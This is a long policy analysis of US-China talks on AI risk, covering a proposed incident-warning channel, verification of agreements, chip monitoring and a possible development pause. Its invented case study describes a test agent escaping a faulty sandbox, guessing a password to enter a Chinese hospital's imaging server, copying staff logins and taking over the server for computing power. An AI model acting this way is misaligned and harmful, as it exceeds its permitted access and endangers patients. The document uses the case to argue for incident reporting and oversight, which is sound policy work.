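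At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before the summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes these remarks as a sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy don't fully match.

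Trump objects mainly to outside rules that would bind American companies. The dialogue with China doesn't conflict much with that position, because it has no power over companies, sets no standards and involves only two governments, either of which can stop attending. In the same week, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a proposal to the UN Security Council that Trump would probably reject. It began with small agreements open to every country, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to check one another and finally a global alert system. Bessent offered China an alert system without the first two steps.

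Trump also wrote that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", but Beijing has said otherwise. Standing beside Trump a few hours later, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control", and Guo wants the UN at the centre of global rules. China regulates its own AI companies much more than Washington regulates American ones.

In Shenzhen, Trump again vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", while calling AI "almost completely good" and saying that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. An arrangement for monitoring AI fits that attitude well, but some other parts of Bessent's agenda fit it less well. If American and Chinese officials compared how they test models and then agreed to use the same methods, the result would begin to look like the international regulation that Trump has ruled out. The Shenzhen promise is also a limit, though it would bind armies, not companies.

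Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he sees cooperation as harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees some use in the talks, which could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence. On this view, the agreements are modest as much because of the rivalry as because of Trump's views on regulation.

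### Is the channel working?

The next session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue was due by the end of November. On 21 November *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place. In September China's commerce ministry confirmed the first session within days, so the lack of an announcement after a week suggests that this one was postponed or produced little worth announcing, though officials may also have met quietly.

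News of the breaches at the CIA and other American agencies came out three days before the planned session. No evidence links that news to the silence, but a dispute like this can easily displace a talk about accidents.

Washington could argue that the November deadline was met in any case, because the White House had promised only an "exchange", which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. But the Chinese commerce ministry had promised another session of the AI dialogue led by Bessent and He. An hour between Trump and Xi that also covered trade and Iran would hardly meet that standard.

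The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November. According to VOA, which cites Reuters, communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Negotiators were due to work on the details around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but by 5 December neither government appears to have announced that the line was open. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

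For now, if an American agent crashed the booking system in Ningbo, Washington would probably have to send a warning from Bessent's office to He's, or through the embassies. That could work on an ordinary weekday, but much less well at two in the morning during a naval exercise, when the officials who know each other are asleep and those on duty have no agreed number to call.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The truce in their trade war runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, Bessent and He will negotiate over it and the truce in the same few weeks, and either government could delay one to win concessions on the other.

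## How could the two governments warn each other about an agent incident?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create an incident channel, but neither has explained how it would work. Researchers in both countries have suggested much of the design. Companies would need to report accidents to their own government, and the two governments would need a threshold for telling each other, people on duty at both ends, a standard message, a way to ask for help and some protection for secrets.

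### How serious does an incident have to be?

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Washington's September proposal covered incidents that amount to national security events. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, large-scale response.

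The table applies these four tests to hypothetical accidents in which an American agent reaches a system in China. The answers are judgments, since none of the tests is defined in detail.

| Accident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | National security event (September proposal) | Urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads unpublished files on a statistics website | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
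| Crashes a shipping company's bookings for a day | Yes | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Shuts down a hospital's scanners | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| Enters a power company's control network and changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Arguable |

A test based on harm misses the last accident, which would probably alarm Beijing most because it could look like preparation for sabotage. Triolo's test catches all four, but it would also catch many trivial cases. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, and officials who receive dozens of minor notices will stop reading them carefully.

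The two governments could send notices at two speeds. An urgent notice would cover any accident in which an agent disrupts an essential service or enters its control systems, and a monthly list would cover the rest. Elmgren and Koh, who propose three tiers, want officials to use the channel regularly when there is no emergency. The monthly list would give staff regular practice in using it.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Although the sender of a notice usually knows the cause, the victim often doesn't, so it needs to be able to use the channel before anyone has established whether an intrusion was an accident.

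Chinese experts want much the same thing. According to Phoenix TV, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that American and Chinese experts had already discussed a notification mechanism in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogue. Sun thinks it is technically feasible if the two sides first settle its scope and contacts. Zhou Bo, also of Tsinghua, wants clear conditions for getting in touch, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the longest list of subjects, including unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems.

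The Chinese versions put more weight on reciprocity. According to a summary by aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Both governments would therefore have to write the threshold together and apply it in both directions. They should not expect equal numbers of notices, because American companies run more of the most capable agents. Washington might send ten notices for each one it receives, and some members of Congress would call that a bad deal.

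### Getting the news out of the company

Triolo says both governments would first need rules at home that make large AI companies report serious incidents. An opinion article in Lianhe Zaobao calls this more urgent than a communication line between the governments, because the leading companies don't currently supply the information the line would carry. No federal law requires them to. The Super Intelligence Force is designing a way to report data leaks, hacking and other AI incidents to the American government, but it isn't a regulator, and its recommendations will have no effect until somebody turns them into enforceable measures.

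China requires companies to report network security incidents. Elmgren and Koh write that its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a Chinese engineer whose test agent accidentally accesses a foreign server might not consider this a national emergency.

Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they argue against waiting for it to mature, since setting up the channel will take time too. That seems right, because even without a reporting law, a government whose hospital has been hit could use the channel to ask questions.

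Companies could also decide in advance what counts as an incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, what results will trigger a stronger response, and what that response will be. The same approach would work for accidents. An engineer who finds an agent on a stranger's server at night should be able to look up whom to call without waiting for a lawyer.

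Reporting rules only help once a company has noticed an incident, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case and much longer with the Medicare portal. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, adapted from the way intelligence analysts look for signs of a coming attack. If laboratories in both countries watched for the same signs, the monthly list could include near misses as well as accidents.

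### Who answers, and what they need to know

Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so normal office hours in the two capitals never overlap. Each side therefore needs someone on duty at night. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays. Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, and each shift would also need an interpreter, so each side would need about ten people.

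Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with NIST's testing centre, CAISI, providing expertise. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar line with Moscow, and CAISI knows the laboratories. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the CAC, possibly with the CAC in the lead. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. Xiao would start more modestly, with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies that could grow into something more formal.

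Other agencies may object to any of these choices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists American bodies, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, that could each contribute, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for the diplomacy of reducing AI risk. China has a similar problem. Bessent and He lead the current dialogue, but neither can be available at all hours to approve messages, so the duty staff need permission to send a first notice without asking them.

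Officials who receive a warning also need to understand it. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about the technology while governments make the decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a similar mismatch for the poor results of the 2024 Geneva talks, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

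The first notice can be short. The other side needs to know when the agent got in, whether it has stopped, which internet addresses it used, what it took or changed, and whom to call. Elmgren and Koh name three existing models for a template, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. The form should cover what the agent did and leave the reason for later, because American and Chinese documents differ on how to classify an agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction, and nobody should have to settle that during an emergency.

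The reply to a warning matters as much as the warning itself. A hospital might need a list of the passwords an agent copied, or need a cloud company abroad to save its logs before they expire. The best reason for a government to answer such requests promptly is that it will want the same help one day.

How long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, according to Triolo. Chan recommends "selective sharing", which would begin with limited details and publicly known incidents, as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). For talks on testing models, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises each side not to explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. Incident notices could follow similar limits. Xiao's idea of reporting newly found weaknesses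 is riskier. Details of a flaw in software that hospitals use in both countries would help the other side's hackers as well as its defenders, so the software's maker should get them first.

Triolo also wants the two governments to define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much for now. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to get in touch when something urgent happens. The incident channel fits their narrower plan because it doesn't require either country to give anything up.

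### What made earlier channels work or fail

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at dangerously close range. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred their crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, required agreed signals and set up yearly meetings where naval officers reviewed recent incidents. The meetings continued through very bad years of the Cold War. They worked largely because sailors ran them quietly, both navies had ships to lose, and neither had to limit its fleet. According to Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Americans have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and Zhou has cited the 1972 agreement as a model. However, unlike a ship's captain, a laboratory may not know what its agent did.

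The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are the closest model for the desk itself. Staff in both capitals work around the clock and exchange written notices in fixed formats, mainly about planned missile launches. The centres succeeded because routine messages gave the staff and equipment constant practice, and nobody had to decide whether a particular message was important enough to send. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped sending that treaty's notices but said it would keep announcing missile launches.

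The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 brought American and Chinese officers together to discuss safety at sea. It provided no emergency line, so it was little use in the first hours after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001. China has also cancelled its meetings to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The talks resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still use the agreement as their model for a standing AI dialogue. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Their dialogue would agree on definitions, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the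 physical world, such as a stray drone. The 1998 agreement is evidence that such a forum can review incidents, but not that it can handle a crisis.

In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime and planned a hotline. Hacking of American companies fell for a time, though the decline had begun before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The high-level meetings lapsed after 2017. Because the agreement combined practical help with a promise about spying, distrust over the spying could easily undermine the practical help. Elmgren and Koh avoid this by leaving clear government attacks out of the channel.

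Phone calls between the two governments have failed several times. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 2001 collision. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused, blaming Washington for creating the wrong atmosphere. The military phone line the two countries set up in 2008 also requires 48 hours' notice before a call. But Ruhl cites reports that it helped at least once, in 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used it to assure a Chinese general that no attack was coming. Both sides wanted to talk then, whereas in 2001 and 2023 Beijing was angry and could show it by refusing to talk.

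### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

In this invented case, a laboratory in Boston is testing how well its newest agent can hack. A faulty sandbox setting lets the agent reach the internet at 2 p.m. on a Monday in January. Looking for more computing power, it guesses a weak password and gets into the imaging server of a hospital in Changsha, where it is 3 a.m. on Tuesday.

The agent copies a file of staff logins and starts using the server for its own work. It takes an action every twelve seconds, or 300 in the first hour. An automatic alert is waiting in a queue in Boston, and a nurse in Changsha notices that scans are loading slowly. At hour 3 the scans stop loading and the hospital sends emergency patients elsewhere. At hour 5, after 1,500 actions, an engineer sees the alert and shuts down the test.

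| | Washington, no channel | Beijing, no channel | Washington, with a channel | Beijing, with a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hour 24 | Nothing | Someone using American machines stole logins and shut down a hospital's scanners | A company's test agent escaped, and the company has stopped it | The same, plus which logins to cancel and which engineer to call |
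| Hour 72 | China is blaming it for an attack it knows nothing about | Washington denies an attack that came from American machines | The hospital's logs match the company's list of actions | The same, but not whether a spy agency had a hand in the test |

Without a channel, the laboratory identifies the hospital at hour 8 but tells nobody. Its lawyers can't find a law that clearly requires a report, and they want a full review first. The hospital keeps its network offline for three days because it doesn't know whether the intruder is still inside. At hour 60, China's Ministry of State Security accuses American intelligence. Washington denies it, truthfully as far as its officials know. When the laboratory finally comes forward on the sixth day, its admission looks like a story invented to support the denial.

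If the two governments had a warning channel, and American law required the laboratory to report within four hours of identifying the hospital (no such rule exists), the laboratory would call the American desk at hour 9. The desk would send its first notice at hour 11, 2 p.m. in Beijing, with the times, the addresses and the name of the stolen file. It would leave out whether American intelligence was involved, because the duty officer couldn't check that in two hours and a false assurance would ruin the channel.

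The hospital cancels the logins that evening and has its scanners back the next morning. Chinese investigators ask for the agent's full list of actions, and the laboratory sends it with the details of the sandbox flaw removed. The hospital's logs contain 1,460 of the 1,500 actions on the list, which is reassuring because logs are rarely complete. The investigators would have reason to be suspicious if the logs contained actions from the same addresses that weren't on the list.

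Beijing might still protest in public and demand compensation. The channel also does nothing in the first five hours, and only faster detection in Boston could shorten that period. But it gives Beijing a testable explanation 49 hours before the Ministry of State Security would otherwise have made its accusation.

### A Chinese agent in an American hospital

Suppose instead that the laboratory is in Hangzhou and the hospital is in Cleveland. Again, neither government knows anything at hour 1. By hour 24, local television has reported that ambulances are going elsewhere, and a security company hired by the hospital has found Chinese addresses in the logs. The FBI knows this too. American officials have just been through the ARTEX break-ins, so many would assume an attack. By hour 72, without a channel between the governments, the security company may have published its findings and senators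 may be calling for sanctions. The Chinese embassy would have denied everything, perhaps as sincerely as Washington did in the other case.

Public pressure builds faster in this version, so an early notice is more useful, but it may also be harder to send. A CAC official who hears from the Hangzhou laboratory at hour 9 might wait for approval from the foreign ministry and the security services, because an embarrassing notice could hurt the official's career more than a late one would. The two governments could reduce this delay by agreeing on the wording of the first notice in advance, so that the official only fills in the times and addresses.

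If the notice arrives at hour 11, Washington knows by hour 24 which logins to cancel, and by hour 72 the FBI can compare the laboratory's list with the hospital's logs. The FBI would probably still open a criminal investigation, and the hospital might sue. Chinese companies will be reluctant to report if their notices end up as evidence in an Ohio court. Both governments could promise not to use a notice itself in court or as grounds for sanctions, but could still use anything they find independently.

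Open weights create another difficulty. If a criminal had run a downloaded copy of the Hangzhou laboratory's model on a rented server, Beijing would have nothing to report. The channel would therefore need to carry questions as well as admissions, so that the American desk could send the addresses and ask whether anyone recognised them. The laboratory could search its records and answer that the agent wasn't its own. If the server was in China, the authorities could ask the hosting company who had rented it.

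### Confessions, cover stories and unanswered calls

A notice reveals something about the sender's abilities. Beijing learns from the Changsha notice that a Boston laboratory has an agent that can escape a sandbox and break into a hospital. But the hospital's logs already record what the intruder did, and the notice doesn't have to name the model or explain how the agent escaped.

A government has the most reason to keep quiet when the victim hasn't noticed anything. Suppose that sending a notice causes a government 1 unit of embarrassment, and that being caught after keeping silent causes 5. Silence then causes less embarrassment on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A hospital whose scanners stop working will certainly investigate, but an agent that only read some files may never be discovered. The channel will probably work better for visible accidents than for hidden ones,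 unless companies publish their own incidents or staff can safely report them.

A government could also pass off spying as a laboratory accident. Sending the notice early would hurt its own operation, because a useful notice contains the addresses, times and stolen logins that the victim could use to throw the spies out and look for them elsewhere. The trick makes more sense once the victim has found the intruder, when the spies have little left to lose. Officials should therefore trust a notice more if it arrives before they have complained. They should also look at where the incidents happen over time. Accidental agents would probably turn up in all sorts of poorly protected places, so a run of "accidents" at military research institutes would be hard to believe.

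The two governments can't write a rule that stops one of them from ignoring the other in a crisis, but they can make it less likely by using the channel all year, so that silence would break a routine. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes that case in its title. Written notices also help, because they arrive even if nobody picks up the phone, and an official who has orders not to reply can still read which logins to cancel. In the invented Taiwan crisis, a notice explaining the blackout would have helped both commanders even if neither government had been willing to answer it.

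## Could the two countries agree on limits to agents?

A warning channel would leave both governments free to build and use whatever agents they like. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements the two governments announced in September restrain neither country and include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan classifies them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. Limits on agents would be harder to agree on because each government would have to give something up and would want to know that the other had done the same.

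### What one government can see of the other's AI

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, works much better for hardware than for software. Satellites can photograph data centres, and investigators can trace many chips because only a few companies make them. A government can also test any model a foreign company has released.

Limits on an agent's instructions would be hard to check because the instructions are a few lines of text on a private server. An officer could delete "stay out of power stations" and put it back before inspectors arrive. Copies are even harder to check, since copying a model doesn't change the original and the copy fits on a portable drive.

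| | Visible from outside? | Visible to inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Mostly, by satellite | Yes |
| The location of chips | Partly, from sales records | Yes, at sites they know about |
| A released model | Yes, if testers can download it or buy access | Yes |
| An unreleased model | No | Only if the company shows it to them |
| An agent's instructions | No | Only during the visit |
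| A copied model | No | Only if they know where to look |

### Sharing test methods

The easiest agreement would be to exchange testing methods, such as ways to find out whether an agent can escape a sandbox. MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, under which each government adopts whatever it finds useful in the other's methods and neither makes its own precautions conditional on the other's.

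Neither side can cheat on such an exchange, because neither has promised to restrain itself. MacCarthy and Schonander compare it to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of that announcement, since each wanted to keep humans in charge anyway. But parallel action produces only the precautions each country would take by itself. In the worked example of the race, waiting was the better choice only for a country that was fairly confident the other would wait too, and parallel action gives little assurance of that.

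China would learn from people who test the most capable agents, and Americans would get safer versions of the Chinese models that many of them use. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Sharing tests would mean giving up some secrecy, which is risky because a test that shows whether a model can help build a weapon may also show people how to get that help. American testers could check a Chinese company's results by downloading its open-weight model and repeating the tests. Chinese testers couldn't easily do the same with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer to Chinese companies, so Beijing would have to rely more on trust.

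Some American politicians are wary of any talks with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. This is a reasonable worry, since an expert who explains how a model fails may also reveal how the company built it. The risk is smaller if the experts discuss only released models, and larger if inspectors enter laboratories. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were more open to talks, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines.

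### What unofficial talks have produced

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The two institutions published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides see where they perceived different risks.

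Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* records that the participants also agreed to stress human control over nuclear decisions, a principle Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024. It is hard to tell how much the experts influenced the presidents, because most accounts of the dialogue come from people who took part. One of them, R. David Edelman, claims only that such dialogues give busy officials ideas they have no time to develop themselves and can disown if they dislike them (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026).

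Other groups have discussed related topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains joint recommendations from a dialogue in Beijing that covered chips and AI. In August 2026, a Track 1.5 dialogue, which brings together officials and outside experts, had AI cooperation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

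### Acting together against criminals and terrorists

The Brookings-Tsinghua group's most detailed work is on misuse by criminals and terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by the group's members, Kyle Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, and an exchange of information about people who try to misuse them. The guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals pick the least restrictive model in either country. Suppose American models refuse 99% of requests to write malicious software and Chinese models refuse 60%. Criminals would use a Chinese model, so raising the American figure to 99.9% would protect almost nobody.

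Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese member of the group, thinks this subject is easier than most because neither country has to restrain its own AI development. Chinese companies would still have to add safeguards, though anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. The United States would have to reveal some of what it knows about hackers. Criminals and suspected Chinese state groups have both used ARTEX, so Beijing could learn from an American list of ARTEX users which of its own operations the FBI had noticed. The two governments would probably share only cases that clearly involved ordinary crime.

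Each side could test the other's released models to check compliance with the guidelines. It could also see whether the other's police act on the information it sends, since arrests usually become public.

### Leaving hospitals, power grids and nuclear command alone

The two governments could also forbid their agents to attack certain targets, and the red lines Paul Triolo proposes might do this. He presents them as a tool for managing crises. The best argument for them is that a government in a crisis needs to know beforehand which acts the other side would not tolerate. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has also named critical infrastructure and nuclear command as suitable areas for cooperation.

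A ban on attacking hospitals and power grids would protect both countries. Military planners would lose the option of cutting power to an enemy port, and spies might lose more, depending on how the ban defined an attack. If it covered only disruption, an agent could stay inside a power company's control network for years, ready to cut the power. If it covered entry, it would outlaw spying that both governments do and would probably continue. A compromise would be to forbid entry by agents while leaving human hackers out of the agreement. One reason to treat agents differently is that an agent can stray into a control system that nobody told it to touch and do damage there before anyone notices.

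The victim could often detect a violation from its logs but might not be able to tell who was responsible. If an agent shut down a hospital in Ohio, Beijing could blame criminals, perhaps correctly. Similar arguments arose over who had broken the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

A ban limited to sending agents into each other's nuclear command systems would have the best chance of success. Criminals have little reason to break into these systems, so an intrusion would more clearly be the work of a government. An intrusion could also make either president fear losing the ability to retaliate, and neither country wants that. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach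 than agreements on either alone.

### Detailed rules on human control

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi have already endorsed human involvement in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests going through nuclear weapons systems and possible conflicts step by step to find where AI creates risks, and then agreeing on red lines. A rule for nuclear warnings might let software report a missile launch, but require two people to confirm it from separate sensors and forbid the software to recommend a response. Only the head of state could order a launch.

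Limits would give each country some protection against a war started by the other's software, but they would also slow its own forces and may make a drone that has lost its radio link unusable. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because a missile fired by a machine looks the same as one fired by an officer. The two armed forces could publish their rules and invite each other to exercises, but either could change its software after the visitors left.

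In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, by Hass and Chan, Chan judged that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its military abilities. An unverified promise can still work if both governments would want to keep it anyway. That is plausible for nuclear launches but much less so for drones.

### Limits on training and releasing dangerous models

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants talks to lead to real constraints on China's development of AI, in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The case for constraints is that sharing advice does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Limits would give both countries time to learn how to control their agents. The United States would give up some of its lead, and China some of its chance to catch up. If the limits covered model releases, China would also give up part of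 its open-weight strategy.

Most proposals for such limits would limit compute, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure danger directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides monitoring into three jobs: watching the chips in known data centres, following new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a few companies make nearly all of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

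Hidden chips would be the main weakness in verifying an agreement. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because they need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner, enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

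Known data centres would need inspectors or monitoring devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow continuous on-site checks. It would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training a large model more than running one, because training requires chips to exchange data faster. The draft's defenders could cite American meat plants as a precedent, since they may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

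Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what chips are doing:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The last three could start fairly soon. The other three need more research, and a determined government could probably evade them today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. American officials could first try it out on export controls. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen.

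Even perfect monitoring of training would miss some dangerous agents. ARTEX, for example, is scaffolding that became a threat by using models that were already public.

### How long could a pause last?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop advancing their best models in 2035, and restart in 2040. Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to examine whether a pause could last that long. Each country can cheat by training models in secret, and the other can deter this only if it would find out in time to restart its own research.

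At the beginning of Gan's pause, the weaker country is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up in secret, because it would lose the leader's ideas, on which it relies heavily. Both countries keep buying chips for permitted uses, so a country that cheats later has more chips to divert. After two years, it could catch up in under six months. Monitoring has to become faster and more expensive until it costs more than the pause is worth. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

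Gan assumed most of the inputs, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The reasoning still suggests that a pause should also limit purchases of new chips, and that cheap monitoring devices are worth developing before anyone needs them.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

The United States could use its export controls as a bargaining tool, but experts disagree about whether to tighten or loosen them. A May 2026 article on the news site Domino Theory covers the main positions.

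McGuire wants to pair safety talks with tighter controls, so that a larger lead would let Washington write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also favours tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would also benefit commercially from the controls. Bessent believes China agreed to talk because the United States is ahead, and says the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were.

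Triolo replies that Anthropic never explains how safety talks would survive the anger that tighter controls would cause. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they haven't stopped China from building powerful AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the safety talks.

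Under Mallaby's trade, Beijing could break its promise after receiving the chips, and Washington couldn't take them back. More chips would also make a pause harder to police. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Washington could reduce both problems by selling chips in instalments, for use only in data centres that inspectors can visit.

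The offer would also have to be attractive to China. Beijing has blocked many purchases of Nvidia's H200, so permission to buy more of them would be worth little. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If he allows those sales without asking for anything on safety, the United States will have less to offer in Mallaby's trade.

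### Is nuclear arms control a good model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The comparison holds best for the politics. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while they were bitter rivals, because each could destroy the other. In 1946 the Americans proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Beijing could easily make the same objection to a pause that begins while American models are ahead, which is a point in favour of Mallaby's trade.

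Chips also somewhat resemble enriched uranium, since they are physical, scarce and hard to make. But they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts have no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance.

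AI models differ from nuclear weapons most clearly in that people can copy them by downloading them. Private companies also build most AI systems, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Many people want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors begin with governments' declarations of how much nuclear material they hold, but a declaration of how many copies of a model exist would be out of date within minutes.

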